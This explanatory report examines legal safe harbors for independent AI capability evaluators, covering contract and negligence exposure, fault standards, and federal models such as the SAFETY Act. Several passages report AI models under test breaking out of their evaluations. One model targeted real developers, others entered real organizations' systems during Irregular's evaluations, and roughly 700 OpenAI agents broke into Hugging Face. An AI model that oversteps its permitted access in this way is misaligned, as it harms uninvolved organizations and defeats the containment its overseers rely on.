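# Statutory safe harbors for evaluators of AI capabilities

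## What do AI evaluators do, and who could sue them?

A statutory safe harbor for evaluators of AI capabilities is a law that protects people who test advanced AI models from liability if they meet its conditions. Evaluators are people or organizations, independent of a model's developer, who test what the model can do or judge the developer's safety measures. The field is small. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives as examples four private organizations (METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular) and two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. An evaluator's mistake can cost other people money or injure them, and unless a statute provides otherwise, the ordinary law of contracts and negligence determines who pays.

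### Evaluations, thresholds and audits

A capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something dangerous, such as help build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack. The evaluator gives the model tasks and records how far it gets. Most evaluators work through an ordinary programming interface, sending inputs and reading outputs. A few get more access, such as a version of the model with fewer safeguards, which shows what the model can do when it does not refuse. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks for this work and often get only days. Developers test their own models too. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes a two-stage routine among the forum's member companies, in which internal teams assess a model's capabilities and then its safeguards, and outsiders may support either stage.

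The UK AI Security Institute published one such result in August 2026. It had given Anthropic's Mythos 5 model internet access for an evaluation, and the model targeted real software developers, according to *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026), an article on the news site The Record.

That result describes what a model did in a test, whereas a threshold finding places the model above or below a capability threshold. A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous capability at which a developer must add safeguards, pause or hold back a release. An evaluator makes a wrongful clearance by placing a model below the threshold when it is actually above, and the opposite error is a false alarm.

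Even a careful evaluator may clear a dangerous model. Completing a dangerous task shows that a model can do it, but a model may fail because the test was short or the evaluator did not find the right way to ask. Brundage and colleagues note that the worst behavior an evaluation uncovers is only a lower bound on the worst the system could do. Much of the law discussed below depends on the difference between a mistaken clearance and a careless one.

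An audit checks whether a developer has complied with a law or with its own published safety framework. Illinois's SB 315, which the legislature passed in 2026, requires the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a separate bill on AI auditing, the Illinois auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations, assess the company's internal controls and sign the result. Brundage and colleagues use "audit" more broadly, to include capability evaluations. Separating audits from evaluations helps in analyzing liability, because a court can repeat an auditor's comparison of conduct with a written text, whereas an evaluator estimates what an AI system can do, often with no agreed method.

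Evaluators also differ in their ties to the developer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) distinguishes developers who test their own models, contractors who test for them, and third parties with no commercial or contractual ties to the developer. Many private evaluators fall between the last two groups because they need the developer's permission to see anything that is not public. The developer can sue them under the agreement that gives them access. Researchers who test a model uninvited have no such agreement and worry mainly about criminal and copyright law.

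### Claims by the developer

A developer that sues for breach of contract must prove that the parties had an agreement, that the evaluator broke one of its terms, and that a loss resulted. It does not have to prove carelessness unless the evaluator promised only to take reasonable care. An evaluator that promised to keep a test environment isolated and did not do so is in breach, however hard it tried.

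Negligence requires more, because the developer must show that the evaluator owed it a duty, fell short of the care that a reasonable professional would take, and caused damage. Many American courts do not allow negligence claims between parties to a contract when the loss is purely financial, and leave them to the terms they agreed. The developer would also need a benchmark for reasonable care, and the field has few. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently* (2026) cites surveys that found auditors lack shared standards, tools and protections. Without shared standards, the developer cannot easily point to a rule that the evaluator broke, but the evaluator would also have difficulty showing that it followed one.

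Leaked secrets are a more concrete danger. Here the developer must prove that the information was confidential and that the evaluator disclosed it or failed to guard it as promised. Trade-secret law adds a claim if the information is valuable because it is secret, the owner took reasonable steps to protect it, and someone wrongfully took or disclosed it. More thorough assessments increase the exposure because they require more of the developer's secrets. Brundage and colleagues, for example, want auditors to see model internals, training processes and governance records. Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to public models in March 2026 and probed its systems in May. It believes they reached no sensitive information and treated both episodes as near-misses. SC Media's *METR discloses 2 security incidents, including $600,000 model credit theft*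 (2026) adds that over three weeks the thieves used about $600,000 of credits provided by an unnamed developer.

A false alarm from an evaluator could cost a developer a lot of money through delayed releases, lost customers or a lower share price. Brundage and colleagues give a lawsuit over such losses as their example of what an auditor might fear, even when it reached its findings in good faith. The developer would have to prove that the finding was wrong, that a breach or carelessness made it wrong, and that the finding, rather than other bad news, caused the loss. If it sued over the publication itself, as defamation or disparagement, it would also have to prove a false statement of fact and the degree of fault those claims require.

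Contracts can limit all of these claims. Professional service agreements commonly exclude lost profits, which would remove most of the damages from a false alarm, and cap the rest, often at the fee. Courts may refuse to enforce such clauses in cases of gross negligence or willful misconduct. It is hard to know how often evaluators have obtained these terms, because developers grant access through one-off contracts that, as Brundage and colleagues observe, the public rarely sees. These contracts also let developers influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment, so a developer can often catch a false alarm before it does damage.

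That control may weaken. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a legal framework that would require evaluators to protect confidential information but otherwise let them publish nearly anything, including criticism of the developer. Such a rule would make evaluators more independent, but it would also let their mistakes reach the public unfiltered.

### Claims by victims of a wrongful clearance

Suppose an evaluator reports that a model falls below the threshold for help with biological weapons, the developer releases the model, and someone uses it to make a weapon that injures or kills people. To hold the evaluator liable for negligence, the victims or their families would have to prove that it owed them a duty even though they had never dealt with it, that it did not take reasonable care, and that its error caused the harm.

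The open legal question is whether evaluators owe a duty of care to people harmed by the models they evaluate. Courts are generally reluctant to hold a professional liable to everyone its advice might affect. They are more willing when someone suffers physical injury and the professional had taken on a task meant to protect others, a description that fits capability evaluation fairly well. An evaluator would reply that it only gave an opinion and that the developer decided to release the model. There are also no settled standards for how much testing is enough, so a jury might hear two honest experts disagree about it.

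These claims are hard to win, but a single success could ruin an evaluator. Brundage and colleagues point out that auditors typically have far less capital than developers or insurers, and may face liability out of proportion to their fees and their part in the harm. They expect some auditors to turn down the highest-risk systems as a result, even though independent testing is most valuable for those systems. The damages could be very large. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which that group and three other nonprofits filed against five developers, cites a warning in Anthropic's share-offering documents that the whole insurance industry may be unable to underwrite the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. A liability cap in the evaluator's contract with the developer does not limit what these claimants can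 recover.

### Claims by investors and customers

Evaluators write reports partly so that other people can rely on them. Brundage and colleagues hope that businesses, government agencies, investors and insurers will use audits in place of their own inquiries, and that a company will be able to cite an audit as evidence that it took reasonable care. If that happens, more people will have a possible claim against evaluators.

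A reader who lost money would have to prove that the report contained a false or misleading statement, that they reasonably relied on it, and that doing so caused the loss. If the misstatement was careless, courts in many states also ask whether the evaluator intended the report for that reader or for a limited group that includes the reader. A fraud claim has no such limit, but the reader must prove that the evaluator knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

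Evaluators have no contract with most of their readers, but they can limit what they vouch for by stating in the report what they tested, which version of the model they used, whom the report is for and how confident they are. Such a disclaimer does not bind readers as a contract would, though readers will find it hard to justify relying on the report for anything broader. The wording has to address what accountants call the expectations gap, the difference between what the public thinks an audit guarantees and what the auditor agreed to check. It also has to address the fact that a developer can change its system within days of the test.

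Investors have so far sued the companies. Legal 500's *When AI Hype Meets The Courtroom* (2026) cites Cornerstone Research's count of AI-related securities class actions in the United States: seven in 2023, 15 in 2024, 16 in 2025 and another 15 by the middle of 2026. The typical complaint is that a company exaggerated its AI or hid what it cost. An evaluator would be more likely to be drawn into such a case if a developer quoted the evaluator's clearance to investors and that clearance proved wrong.

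### Claims by people whom the test harms

In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google each disclosed that models under test had entered real organizations' computer systems during evaluations run by Irregular, an Israeli security company. According to Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, Irregular treats the breaches as one issue, which it reported to the developers in late July. The developers disclosed the breaches at different times, Google last. In Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, attributes them to human error and time pressure, saying that staff had not set up the isolation controls as intended. METR, by contrast, said in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of any agent hacking a third party.

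An organization that suffered such an intrusion would have to prove that the evaluator had a duty to contain its test, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that the intrusion did measurable damage. Of all the claims against evaluators, this looks the easiest to prove, because no criminal's act comes between the mistake and the harm, the duty to contain a hazardous test is familiar, and the head of the company has publicly described an error. Anti-hacking statutes also allow some civil suits, but they generally require intentional access, which fits a misconfigured test poorly.

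Contracts may make the evaluator's position worse if they include an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's loss when an outsider sues. PLUS (2026), a professional society for the liability insurance trade, describes agreements in which a vendor takes on most or all of its client's risk in this way. ACC Docket, a magazine for in-house lawyers, notes that a cap on liability generally does not cover a duty to indemnify against third-party claims. Both discuss AI contracts in general. An evaluator that had signed such terms could owe damages to the hacked organization and also have to reimburse the developer, without a cap, for whatever the developer paid.

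Better configuration would have prevented these incidents, but some risk will remain. Lahav and the UK AI Security Institute have argued that the best test of some models' hacking ability may involve giving them controlled access to the real internet.

### The lawsuits so far

No lawsuit against an AI evaluator over its evaluations has been publicly reported as of November 2026. Plaintiffs have instead sued developers. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in late September over a July incident in which about 700 agents in one of OpenAI's own tests broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* reports that the group's claimed injury is the resources it diverted to educating regulators and the public, and that OpenAI calls the suit meritless. Hugging Face is not a party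 to the suit, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*.

Two more suits followed in November. The complaint by Irreplaceable Education Fund and its allies names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. That list includes all four developers whose models escaped in Irregular's tests, but not Irregular. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names two OpenAI entities and 100 "Does". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that the Does are parties whom the state may identify later. No court had ruled on the state's claims when that article appeared.

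This is weak evidence of legal safety, because the incidents were only months old in November, well within the time the law usually allows for filing. When Martin asked Irregular, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic in August whether any affected organization was considering legal action against them, none answered.

### Why a contract cannot settle the matter

A contract can limit an evaluator's liability only to those who agree to it. If an evaluator charges a developer $200,000 and their contract caps its liability at the fee, the developer can recover no more than that. A hospital whose network the model damaged never agreed to the cap and can claim its whole loss. The evaluator could ask the developer to indemnify it, but the hospital could still sue, and the evaluator would have to pay whatever the developer could not or would not cover. Indemnity would also leave the evaluator financially dependent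 on the company whose models it judges.

A statute can change the legal claims available to people outside the contract, which the contract itself cannot do. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend safe harbors for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice. They also warn against a "liability gap", in which neither the developer nor the auditor would be liable for harm within the scope of the audit. By contrast, in a letter opposing AB 1405, another California auditing bill, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other associations wanted auditors to face legal consequences for misconduct and negligence.

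## How do good faith, gross negligence and willful misconduct differ?

Lawmakers writing a safe harbor have to decide how bad an evaluator's conduct must be for the evaluator to lose protection, and who has to prove it. The usual tests are good faith, gross negligence and willful misconduct, which can lead to different results on the same facts.

Suppose a developer hires an evaluator to find out whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. The evaluator runs a two-year-old biology test, although the publisher has since replaced it with a version that covers laboratory troubleshooting. The model scores just under the threshold. The evaluator's protocol recommends a retest after any score that close, but the report is due the next morning, so the lead scientist skips it and clears the model. The developer releases the model, an attacker uses it to make a toxin, and 40 people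 fall ill. Either the current test or the retest would have exposed the danger. Whether the evaluator owed the victims a duty of care is an open question, but assume the court has held that it did. Without a special statute, the victims then need to prove only carelessness and causation.

### Degrees of fault

On these facts, the victims have a good case for ordinary negligence, meaning simple carelessness. A competent evaluator checks whether its test is current, and a deadline is a weak excuse for skipping a retest that its own protocol recommends.

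Gross negligence is an extreme departure from reasonable care, and willful misconduct is deliberate wrongdoing. Which label fits depends mostly on what the scientist knew. If she had never heard of the newer test and thought the retest was a formality, she was careless. If a colleague had emailed her that the old test missed the skills an attacker would need most, and she signed the report anyway, a jury could well call that gross negligence. If she believed the model was over the threshold and wrote the opposite to keep the client, she committed willful misconduct.

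The boundary of willful misconduct is less clear than this suggests, because the evaluator skipped the retest on purpose, regardless of what she knew. The victims' lawyers would call a deliberate omission willful. She would reply that she meant to skip a step, not to hurt anyone. Some statutes settle the point by requiring knowledge that the act was wrongful or that harm was very likely. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that would protect evaluators, has its own definition.

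Good faith concerns what a person believed, whereas negligence concerns how well she worked. Subjective good faith requires only an honest belief, even a foolish one, while objective good faith requires the belief to be reasonable as well. Federal immunity for doctors who review other doctors' work, for example, depends on reasonable belief. The scientist who had never heard of the newer test acted in subjective good faith, because she honestly believed the model was below the threshold. She would probably not meet the objective standard, because a reasonable scientist would not have been confident without the retest.

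An objective test adds little to the ordinary law, because someone whose belief was reasonable has usually taken reasonable care and would have won anyway. A Texas statute for officers of nonprofit corporations has this weakness. It protects officers who act in good faith, with ordinary care and in a way they reasonably believe is best for the corporation, so it does not protect an officer who was merely careless.

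A subjective test protects far more people, but proving their honesty may take them a long time. The Texas Court of Appeals applied the nonprofit statute in *Bryan D. "Doug" Lippert and Jane Lippert v. Chris Eldridge* (2016). The president of a homeowners' association had shut a couple out of a meeting, and he swore in an affidavit that he had acted in good faith and with ordinary care. The trial judge ruled for him without a trial. The appeals court reversed because bare assertions are not usable evidence, and good faith, ordinary care and reasonable belief are generally questions for a jury. An evaluator that only swore to its honest belief in a result would have the same difficulty, and the victims could demand its emails and test logs to check that claim.

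### How courts recognize gross negligence

No formula separates gross from ordinary negligence. Judges and juries consider how serious and obvious the danger was, what the defendant knew about it, and which precautions it took or skipped. The danger matters a great deal in capability evaluation because the law expects more care when the potential harm is greater. But the evaluator did run a test, record the score and report it, and a defendant that took some real precautions is harder to call grossly negligent.

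States define gross negligence differently. California courts look for an extreme departure from ordinary care or the lack of even scant care. New York courts require conduct closer to recklessness, bordering on intentional wrongdoing. A Texas plaintiff must prove that the risk was extreme and that the defendant actually knew about it and went ahead anyway. Connecticut courts do not treat gross negligence as a separate kind of claim. Yet the state's Good Samaritan law, which protects certain people who give emergency medical help, does not cover gross, willful or wanton negligence, according to a summary by the Connecticut General Assembly.

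These definitions differ because negligence is mostly state law, and courts and legislatures defined gross negligence to solve particular problems. Texas lawmakers wrote their definition for punitive damages, which punish the defendant, so it makes sense that they required a guilty mind. California and New York courts developed much of theirs in disputes over whether to enforce a signed waiver or a contractual limit on liability.

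The same evaluation could therefore count as gross negligence in one state and ordinary negligence in another. In Texas, the scientist who had never heard of the newer test should win, because she did not know about the risk. In California, the victims could argue that using an obsolete test and skipping a retest, on a question about biological weapons, together amount to an extreme departure, and a judge might well leave that to a jury. Lawmakers can avoid this problem by defining gross negligence in the statute.

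### Seven forms of protection, from weakest to strongest

The value of a safe harbor also depends on how far a lawsuit gets before a judge can end it. At the start, a defendant can ask the judge to dismiss the case, and the judge decides whether the plaintiff's allegations, if true, would make a valid claim. If they would, both sides gather evidence by demanding documents and questioning witnesses under oath. The judge can still end the case by summary judgment if the evidence leaves no real dispute for a jury to decide. Gathering evidence is often the expensive part, and an evaluator may have to hand over test logs that contain the developer's secrets.

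| Form of protection | Who has to prove what | Can the case end before the parties gather evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance as evidence | The victim proves negligence; the evaluator may point to its compliance | Not because of the compliance |
| Rebuttable presumption of reasonable care | The evaluator proves compliance; the victim must then answer with evidence of carelessness | Rarely |
| Affirmative defense | The evaluator proves every condition | Only if the complaint itself shows that the conditions hold |
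| Damages cap | The victim proves negligence and losses | No, though a low cap encourages settlement |
| Immunity except for gross negligence | Depends on the wording and the court | Sometimes, if the victim alleges only ordinary negligence |
| Immunity except for willful misconduct | Often the victim, sometimes by a higher standard of proof | Often, unless the victim alleges facts that point to deliberate wrongdoing |
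| Absolute immunity | The evaluator shows that its work falls within the immunity | Usually |

The order is approximate, because a low liability cap can protect an evaluator better than an affirmative defense whose conditions the evaluator cannot meet. The forms also overlap, since an immunity may work as an affirmative defense that the defendant must raise and prove.

Where compliance with a recognized procedure is only evidence, the jury decides how much weight to give it. In the example, this evidence could hurt the evaluator, because the evaluator skipped the retest that its procedure recommended.

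Under a rebuttable presumption, once the evaluator proves that it complied, the court presumes that it took reasonable care until the victims show otherwise. This may add little protection, because victims in a negligence case already have to prove carelessness, and under the usual federal rule a presumption only requires the other side to produce some evidence against it. The publication date of the newer test might be enough. Some states require the other side to disprove the presumed fact. Lawmakers can also require clear and convincing evidence, which means that the victims must show carelessness to be highly probable, not just more likely than not.

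An affirmative defense defeats the claim even if the victims prove carelessness. Ohio, for example, offers one to companies that follow a recognized cybersecurity program and then suffer a data breach. In the evaluator's case, the outcome would depend on how the conditions are worded. If the evaluator has to prove that it carried out every required step, it might win, because its protocol only recommended the retest. The defense fails if the evaluator has to prove that it used current methods, because its test was old.

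A damages cap leaves the evaluator liable but limits the damages it owes. If a jury awarded 40 victims $30 million and the cap were $2 million, they would receive an average of $50,000 each instead of $750,000. The evaluator would still have to pay its lawyers, but an insurer could calculate the worst case in advance.

### Immunity except for gross negligence: the Volunteer Protection Act

Congress passed the Volunteer Protection Act in 1997 after finding that fear of lawsuits deterred people from volunteering. Under the U.S. Code's *Volunteer Protection* (2020) chapter, no volunteer for a nonprofit or government body "shall be liable for harm" if she acted within her responsibilities and held any license the work required. The protection does not cover harm caused by gross negligence, recklessness, a crime, willful misconduct or "conscious, flagrant indifference" to the victim's rights or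 safety. The act defines none of these terms. It remains in force, and Congress last amended the liability section in 2018 (*Limitation on liability for volunteers*).

Under this standard, the scientist who had never heard of the newer test would probably escape liability, but the one a colleague had warned probably would not. The act would protect a scientist only if she were a volunteer, meaning that she received no more than $500 a year beyond her expenses. It also does not change the organization's liability. A retired biologist who tests models for a nonprofit without pay could rely on the act, and the victims would sue the nonprofit instead.

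States may opt out of the act for lawsuits in which all parties are their own citizens. They may also limit the protection to cases where the organization has insurance or another secure source of payment for victims. An AI statute could usefully include the same condition, so that the 40 victims would have someone to collect from.

Another federal law applies the same standard to people whether or not they are paid. It covers those who have completed approved security training and report an incident through a recognized program, unless they are "guilty of gross negligence or willful misconduct". Lawmakers could adapt this law to evaluators by requiring approved testing procedures instead of training.

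Courts have disagreed about who must prove gross negligence. In the case of the homeowners' association, the Texas Court of Appeals also considered the federal act and put the whole burden on the volunteer, because the act protects him "if" its conditions hold. Nonprofit Issues' *Spectator Who Helped Game Officials Is Protected Volunteer* describes a Connecticut case in which a player ran into the first-down marker that a 16-year-old spectator was holding at a youth football game. The trial court ruled for the spectator because the player had not proved gross negligence. Careful drafting can remove the doubt. A different Texas immunity law requires proof from the person "seeking to establish liability", and a court there read that phrase as putting the burden on the plaintiff.

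The act has had mixed success in ending cases early. In *Judy C. Lynch & others vs. Keith D. Crawford & others* (2019), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court held that it gives volunteers immunity from suit as well as from liability, which means they have a right to avoid the litigation itself and not only a judgment against them. A defendant with immunity from suit can appeal immediately if the judge refuses to end the case. The court reasoned that Congress wanted to spare volunteers the expense of litigation as well as the judgment. It also discussed an earlier ruling, in which it had found that insurers might be reluctant to report suspected fraud if they were protected only at the end of a lawsuit. The same argument applies to evaluators who report a dangerous capability and worry that a developer will sue over a false alarm.

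Keith Crawford, the volunteer chair of a health center's board, won the right to appeal early but lost the appeal because the parties disputed his role and his intentions. The first of the two lawsuits was filed in October 2013, and the ruling came in December 2019.

Other volunteers have avoided a trial through summary judgment. In *Manter v. Abdelhad* (2014), a Massachusetts Superior Court judge ruled that the act barred claims that church volunteers had failed to protect a woman from a priest's abuse. In a 2015 *Opinion and Order*, a federal court in Montana ended a lawsuit over a skier's death after finding no dispute about gross misconduct that needed a trial.

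### Immunity except for willful misconduct, and the 2015 cybersecurity law

In 2015 Congress considered three bills to protect companies that share information about cyberattacks. All three kept liability for willful misconduct, but only the Senate bill also kept it for gross negligence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Passes Cybersecurity Information Sharing Bill* (2015). The two House bills required plaintiffs to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence.

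Under the House wording, the scientist whom a colleague had warned would probably win, because the email proves that she knew the test had a gap, but not that she meant to mislead anyone or knew the model was dangerous. Only the scientist who lied would still be liable, and the victims might never find out that she had lied. To survive a motion to dismiss, they would have to allege facts that point to deliberate wrongdoing, and the best evidence of that would be in the evaluator's own files.

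The bill that the U.S. Senate passed would not have required courts to dismiss claims over gross negligence or willful misconduct, but Congress left that clause out of the liability section of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Under the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024), "No cause of action shall lie or be maintained in any court" against a private entity for monitoring information systems or for sharing or receiving cyber threat indicators, and any such action must be "promptly dismissed".

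The section protects a company only if it acted "in accordance with" the statute, and it has no exception for serious fault. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 6, §1503*, companies must remove personal details unrelated to the threat before they share information, or use a tool that removes them. A company that breaks the rules on sharing may lose its protection even if it acted honestly.

If lawmakers copied this model for evaluators, the result in the example would depend on the rules. If the rules require a current test, the evaluator loses its protection and the victims need to prove only ordinary negligence. If the rules allow the old test and merely recommend a retest, even the scientist who ignored her colleague's email keeps the protection. A judge might also be able to decide early whether a retest was mandatory, because the answer depends on the text of the rules and not on anyone's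 state of mind.

The 2015 act itself would not cover the clearance, because a judgment that a model is below a capability threshold is not a cyber threat indicator. The act might cover an evaluator that passed on details of a software flaw a model had exploited during a test.

The act's original term ended on September 30, 2025. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that it lapsed during that fall's government shutdown and again early in 2026. Congress then extended it through September and, in a stopgap funding bill, through December 11, 2026. DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries want the protections to last through 2035. The defense bill that the House passed would do that, according to MeriTalk's *Industry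 Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. In the Senate, however, committee chairman Rand Paul insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* reported that in early December negotiators were still discussing another stopgap funding bill, which would run into late March.

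Evaluators would need more certainty, because a wrongful clearance may not be discovered for years. The 2015 act partly addresses this by continuing to protect sharing that took place before it expired. An evaluator statute with an expiry date would need a similar rule, based on when the evaluation took place and not when the lawsuit was filed.

### Absolute immunity

Absolute immunity protects people even if they act in bad faith. Judges have it for their rulings, and courts extend it to some people who advise judges. The closest parallel to capability evaluation may be the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *George Mackie vs. Katrin Rouse-Weir* (2025), which was about experts who judge how dangerous a person is. Massachusetts can confine some sex offenders after their sentences if they remain dangerous. Two state-designated examiners must assess the person, and if neither finds him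 dangerous, the state cannot take him to trial.

George Mackie sued two experts over their reports after an appeals court set aside his commitment. The court that heard his appeals in those lawsuits held that the state-designated examiner had absolute immunity because he performed an essential judicial function. It also held that a legal privilege protected both experts' statements, as it protects relevant statements by witnesses in court proceedings "even if uttered maliciously or in bad faith". Trial judges had dismissed both lawsuits on the complaints alone, but with the appeals, the litigation lasted from February 2021 to January 2025.

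Absolute immunity would protect the evaluator in the example from the victims' claims even if the scientist had lied. But a government license alone would probably not bring an evaluator within the Massachusetts rule, because the court asks whether the work is closely associated with the judicial process, and a capability evaluation normally goes to a developer or a regulator. Mackie could also contest the examiners' opinions before a jury and hire his own expert, whereas the 40 victims would have had no chance to challenge the clearance before the developer released the model.

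## How does the SAFETY Act limit liability, and could it cover AI evaluations?

The SAFETY Act (Support Anti-terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies Act) is a 2002 federal law that limits how much victims of a terrorist attack can recover from companies that sold technology or services to prevent it. An evaluator that clears a dangerous model resembles a security company that fails to stop an attack, since in both cases someone else intended the harm. Under the SAFETY Act, the government approves a product or service in advance, and the approval limits any later lawsuit, whereas under the Volunteer Protection Act a court judges the defendant's conduct after the harm.

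Congress passed the SAFETY Act in November 2002 as part of the Homeland Security Act. According to the Department of Homeland Security's implementing rules, *Regulations Implementing the Support Anti-terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies Act of 2002* (2006), the September 11 attacks had fundamentally changed terrorism insurance, and fear of liability was slowing the development of security technology. These rules were still in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, in June 2026.

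### How a company gets approval

The SAFETY Act (U.S. Code, *Support Anti-Terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies*, 2023) defines a "seller" as anyone who sells or otherwise provides an approved technology, and "technology" includes services. The seller applies to DHS with data on the technology and estimates of the threat and of the casualties the technology could prevent. DHS also asks about the seller's liability insurance, including the insurers, limits, exclusions and price. The seller certifies under penalty of perjury that the facts are accurate and complete to the best of its knowledge, but estimates only have to be honest and reasonable.

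DHS weighs seven criteria from the statute and two that it added. They include whether the technology has proved effective, how large the seller's potential liability is, and whether the seller would be unlikely to deploy it without protection. DHS may approve a technology that fails some criteria or reject one for failing a single criterion. It has 30 days to say whether an application is complete and another 90 to decide, and it can extend the second deadline by 45 days without giving a reason. An unsuccessful applicant has no right of appeal. DHS treats the whole application as confidential, including the fact that the company applied. Confidentiality would matter to an evaluator because its tests lose value if developers can train models on them.

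DHS can approve a technology at two levels. Designation limits the damages that victims can recover. Certification adds a presumption that the seller has a complete defense. It requires a closer review, in which the seller supplies safety and hazard analyses and DHS decides whether the technology will perform as intended, conforms to the seller's specifications and is safe for its intended use. A seller must have Designation to get Certification, but it can apply for both at once, and DHS often grants them together.

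Both last five to eight years, and sales made during that time stay protected indefinitely. DHS can also extend protection to earlier sales, but the attack must come after the approval takes effect. For technology still in trials, DHS offers a more limited Designation. It normally lasts no longer than 36 months, and DHS can end it at any time.

### What Designation does to a lawsuit

In the earlier example, an evaluator skipped a retest and cleared a model that an attacker then used to make 40 people ill. Suppose that DHS had designated the evaluator's testing service and required $5 million of insurance, and that the Secretary of Homeland Security later declared the attack an act of terrorism.

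The victims would have to sue in federal court, under a cause of action that the SAFETY Act creates. The law of the state where the attack occurred would still govern most of the case, so they would have to prove a duty of care, carelessness and causation. DHS reads the statute to mean that this is the only claim anyone can bring over the technology's performance, and that the seller is the only possible defendant.

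The court could not award punitive damages or interest for the period before judgment. The evaluator would be liable for noneconomic losses, such as pain and suffering, only in proportion to its responsibility for the harm. Victims with no physical injury could recover nothing for these losses, and DHS's rules do not count mental anguish or fear of injury as physical harm. The court would also subtract from the award any compensation that victims had received or could claim from other sources, such as health insurance or government benefits.

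Finally, the evaluator's total liability for the attack could not exceed the insurance that DHS required it to carry. The table applies these rules to a hypothetical case in which the jury finds the evaluator 25% responsible, the victims are due $8 million from other sources, and state law makes each defendant liable for the entire economic loss.

| Step | Calculation | Victims can recover |
|---|---|---|
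| Jury's verdict | $18 million economic, $12 million noneconomic, $10 million punitive | $40 million |
| No punitive damages | Subtract $10 million | $30 million |
| Evaluator's share of noneconomic loss | Replace $12 million with 25% of it, $3 million | $21 million |
| Compensation from other sources | Subtract $8 million | $13 million |
| Cap at the required insurance | Reduce to $5 million | $5 million |

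The victims would receive an average of $125,000 each from the evaluator. The cap applies even if the evaluator let its insurance lapse, in which case the victims might struggle to collect that much.

DHS sets the insurance requirement case by case, but it cannot require more than the world market reasonably offers, or so much that the cost would unreasonably distort the price of the technology. If an evaluator charges $200,000 for an evaluation and suitable insurance would add $300,000, DHS probably could not require that insurance. The liability cap might therefore be tiny compared with the harm a dangerous model could do.

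The SAFETY Act provides no public money for losses above the cap. An older law, Public Law 85-804, lets the federal government promise to cover a contractor's losses. Since 2003, most agencies have needed DHS's advice on the SAFETY Act and the White House budget office's approval before making that promise for anything DHS could designate under the Act. A federal agency would probably have to follow this process before making the promise to an evaluator working for it.

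### Certification and the government contractor defense

The defense that comes with Certification originated in Boyle v. United Technologies (1988). David Boyle, the copilot of a Marine Corps helicopter, survived its 1983 crash off the coast of Virginia but drowned because he could not get out. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing in part that the escape hatch opened outward and water pressure held it shut. A jury awarded him $725,000. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that state law sometimes cannot hold a contractor liable for the design of military equipment, because the government had discretion over the design and a lawsuit against the contractor would have interfered with that discretion.

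*OSAI Issues Guidance on the Government Contractor Defense* (2015), a post on the legal blog Inside Government Contracts, lists three conditions for the defense. The government must have issued or approved reasonably precise specifications, the product must have conformed to them, and the contractor must have warned the government of any dangers known to the contractor but not to the government.

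The SAFETY Act makes the government contractor defense much easier to use. DHS's review replaces the usual conditions, so sellers can rely on the defense even if their customers are private companies and their products were not built to government specifications. In DHS's view, Congress adopted the defense as it stood in 2002, so later court decisions cannot narrow it for certified sellers.

Victims can overcome the presumption only by proving that the seller acted fraudulently or with willful misconduct when it submitted information to DHS. The department's rules make this harder by requiring both clear and convincing evidence and a "knowing and deliberate intent to deceive the Department". The statute mentions neither requirement, so victims could argue that DHS exceeded its authority.

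This exception covers only fraud in the application. Suppose DHS had certified the evaluator based on an honest application, and years later the evaluator's lead scientist knowingly wrote a false clearance to keep a client. Most of the immunities in the previous section would not protect her. Under the SAFETY Act, however, the victims could not use the fraud exception, because she did not deceive DHS. They would have to argue that a falsified report was not the service DHS had certified, much as a helicopter built with missing bolts would not be the aircraft the government had approved.

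It is unclear whether that argument would succeed. DHS describes the defense as broad and lists claims over defective design and failure to warn as examples of what it bars, but it does not say what happens when a seller departs from its own approved method. The skipped retest raises the same problem. If the certified protocol required a retest after a close score, the victims could argue that they were suing over a different service. If the protocol only recommended one, they would probably lose. DHS generally avoids attaching conditions to its approvals, because claimants could then escape the limits by showing that the seller had broken one. Under its rules, a change in the technology also cannot end an approval automatically or retroactively.

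### Awards and review times

The program started slowly. DHS approved six technologies between October 2003 and February 2005, and 68 more by June 2006, when it issued its final rules. Six commenters had called the application form extremely burdensome, and some said that only large companies could answer every question. In response, DHS revised the form and asked for less financial information at the start. The application would still burden evaluators, since most of them are small.

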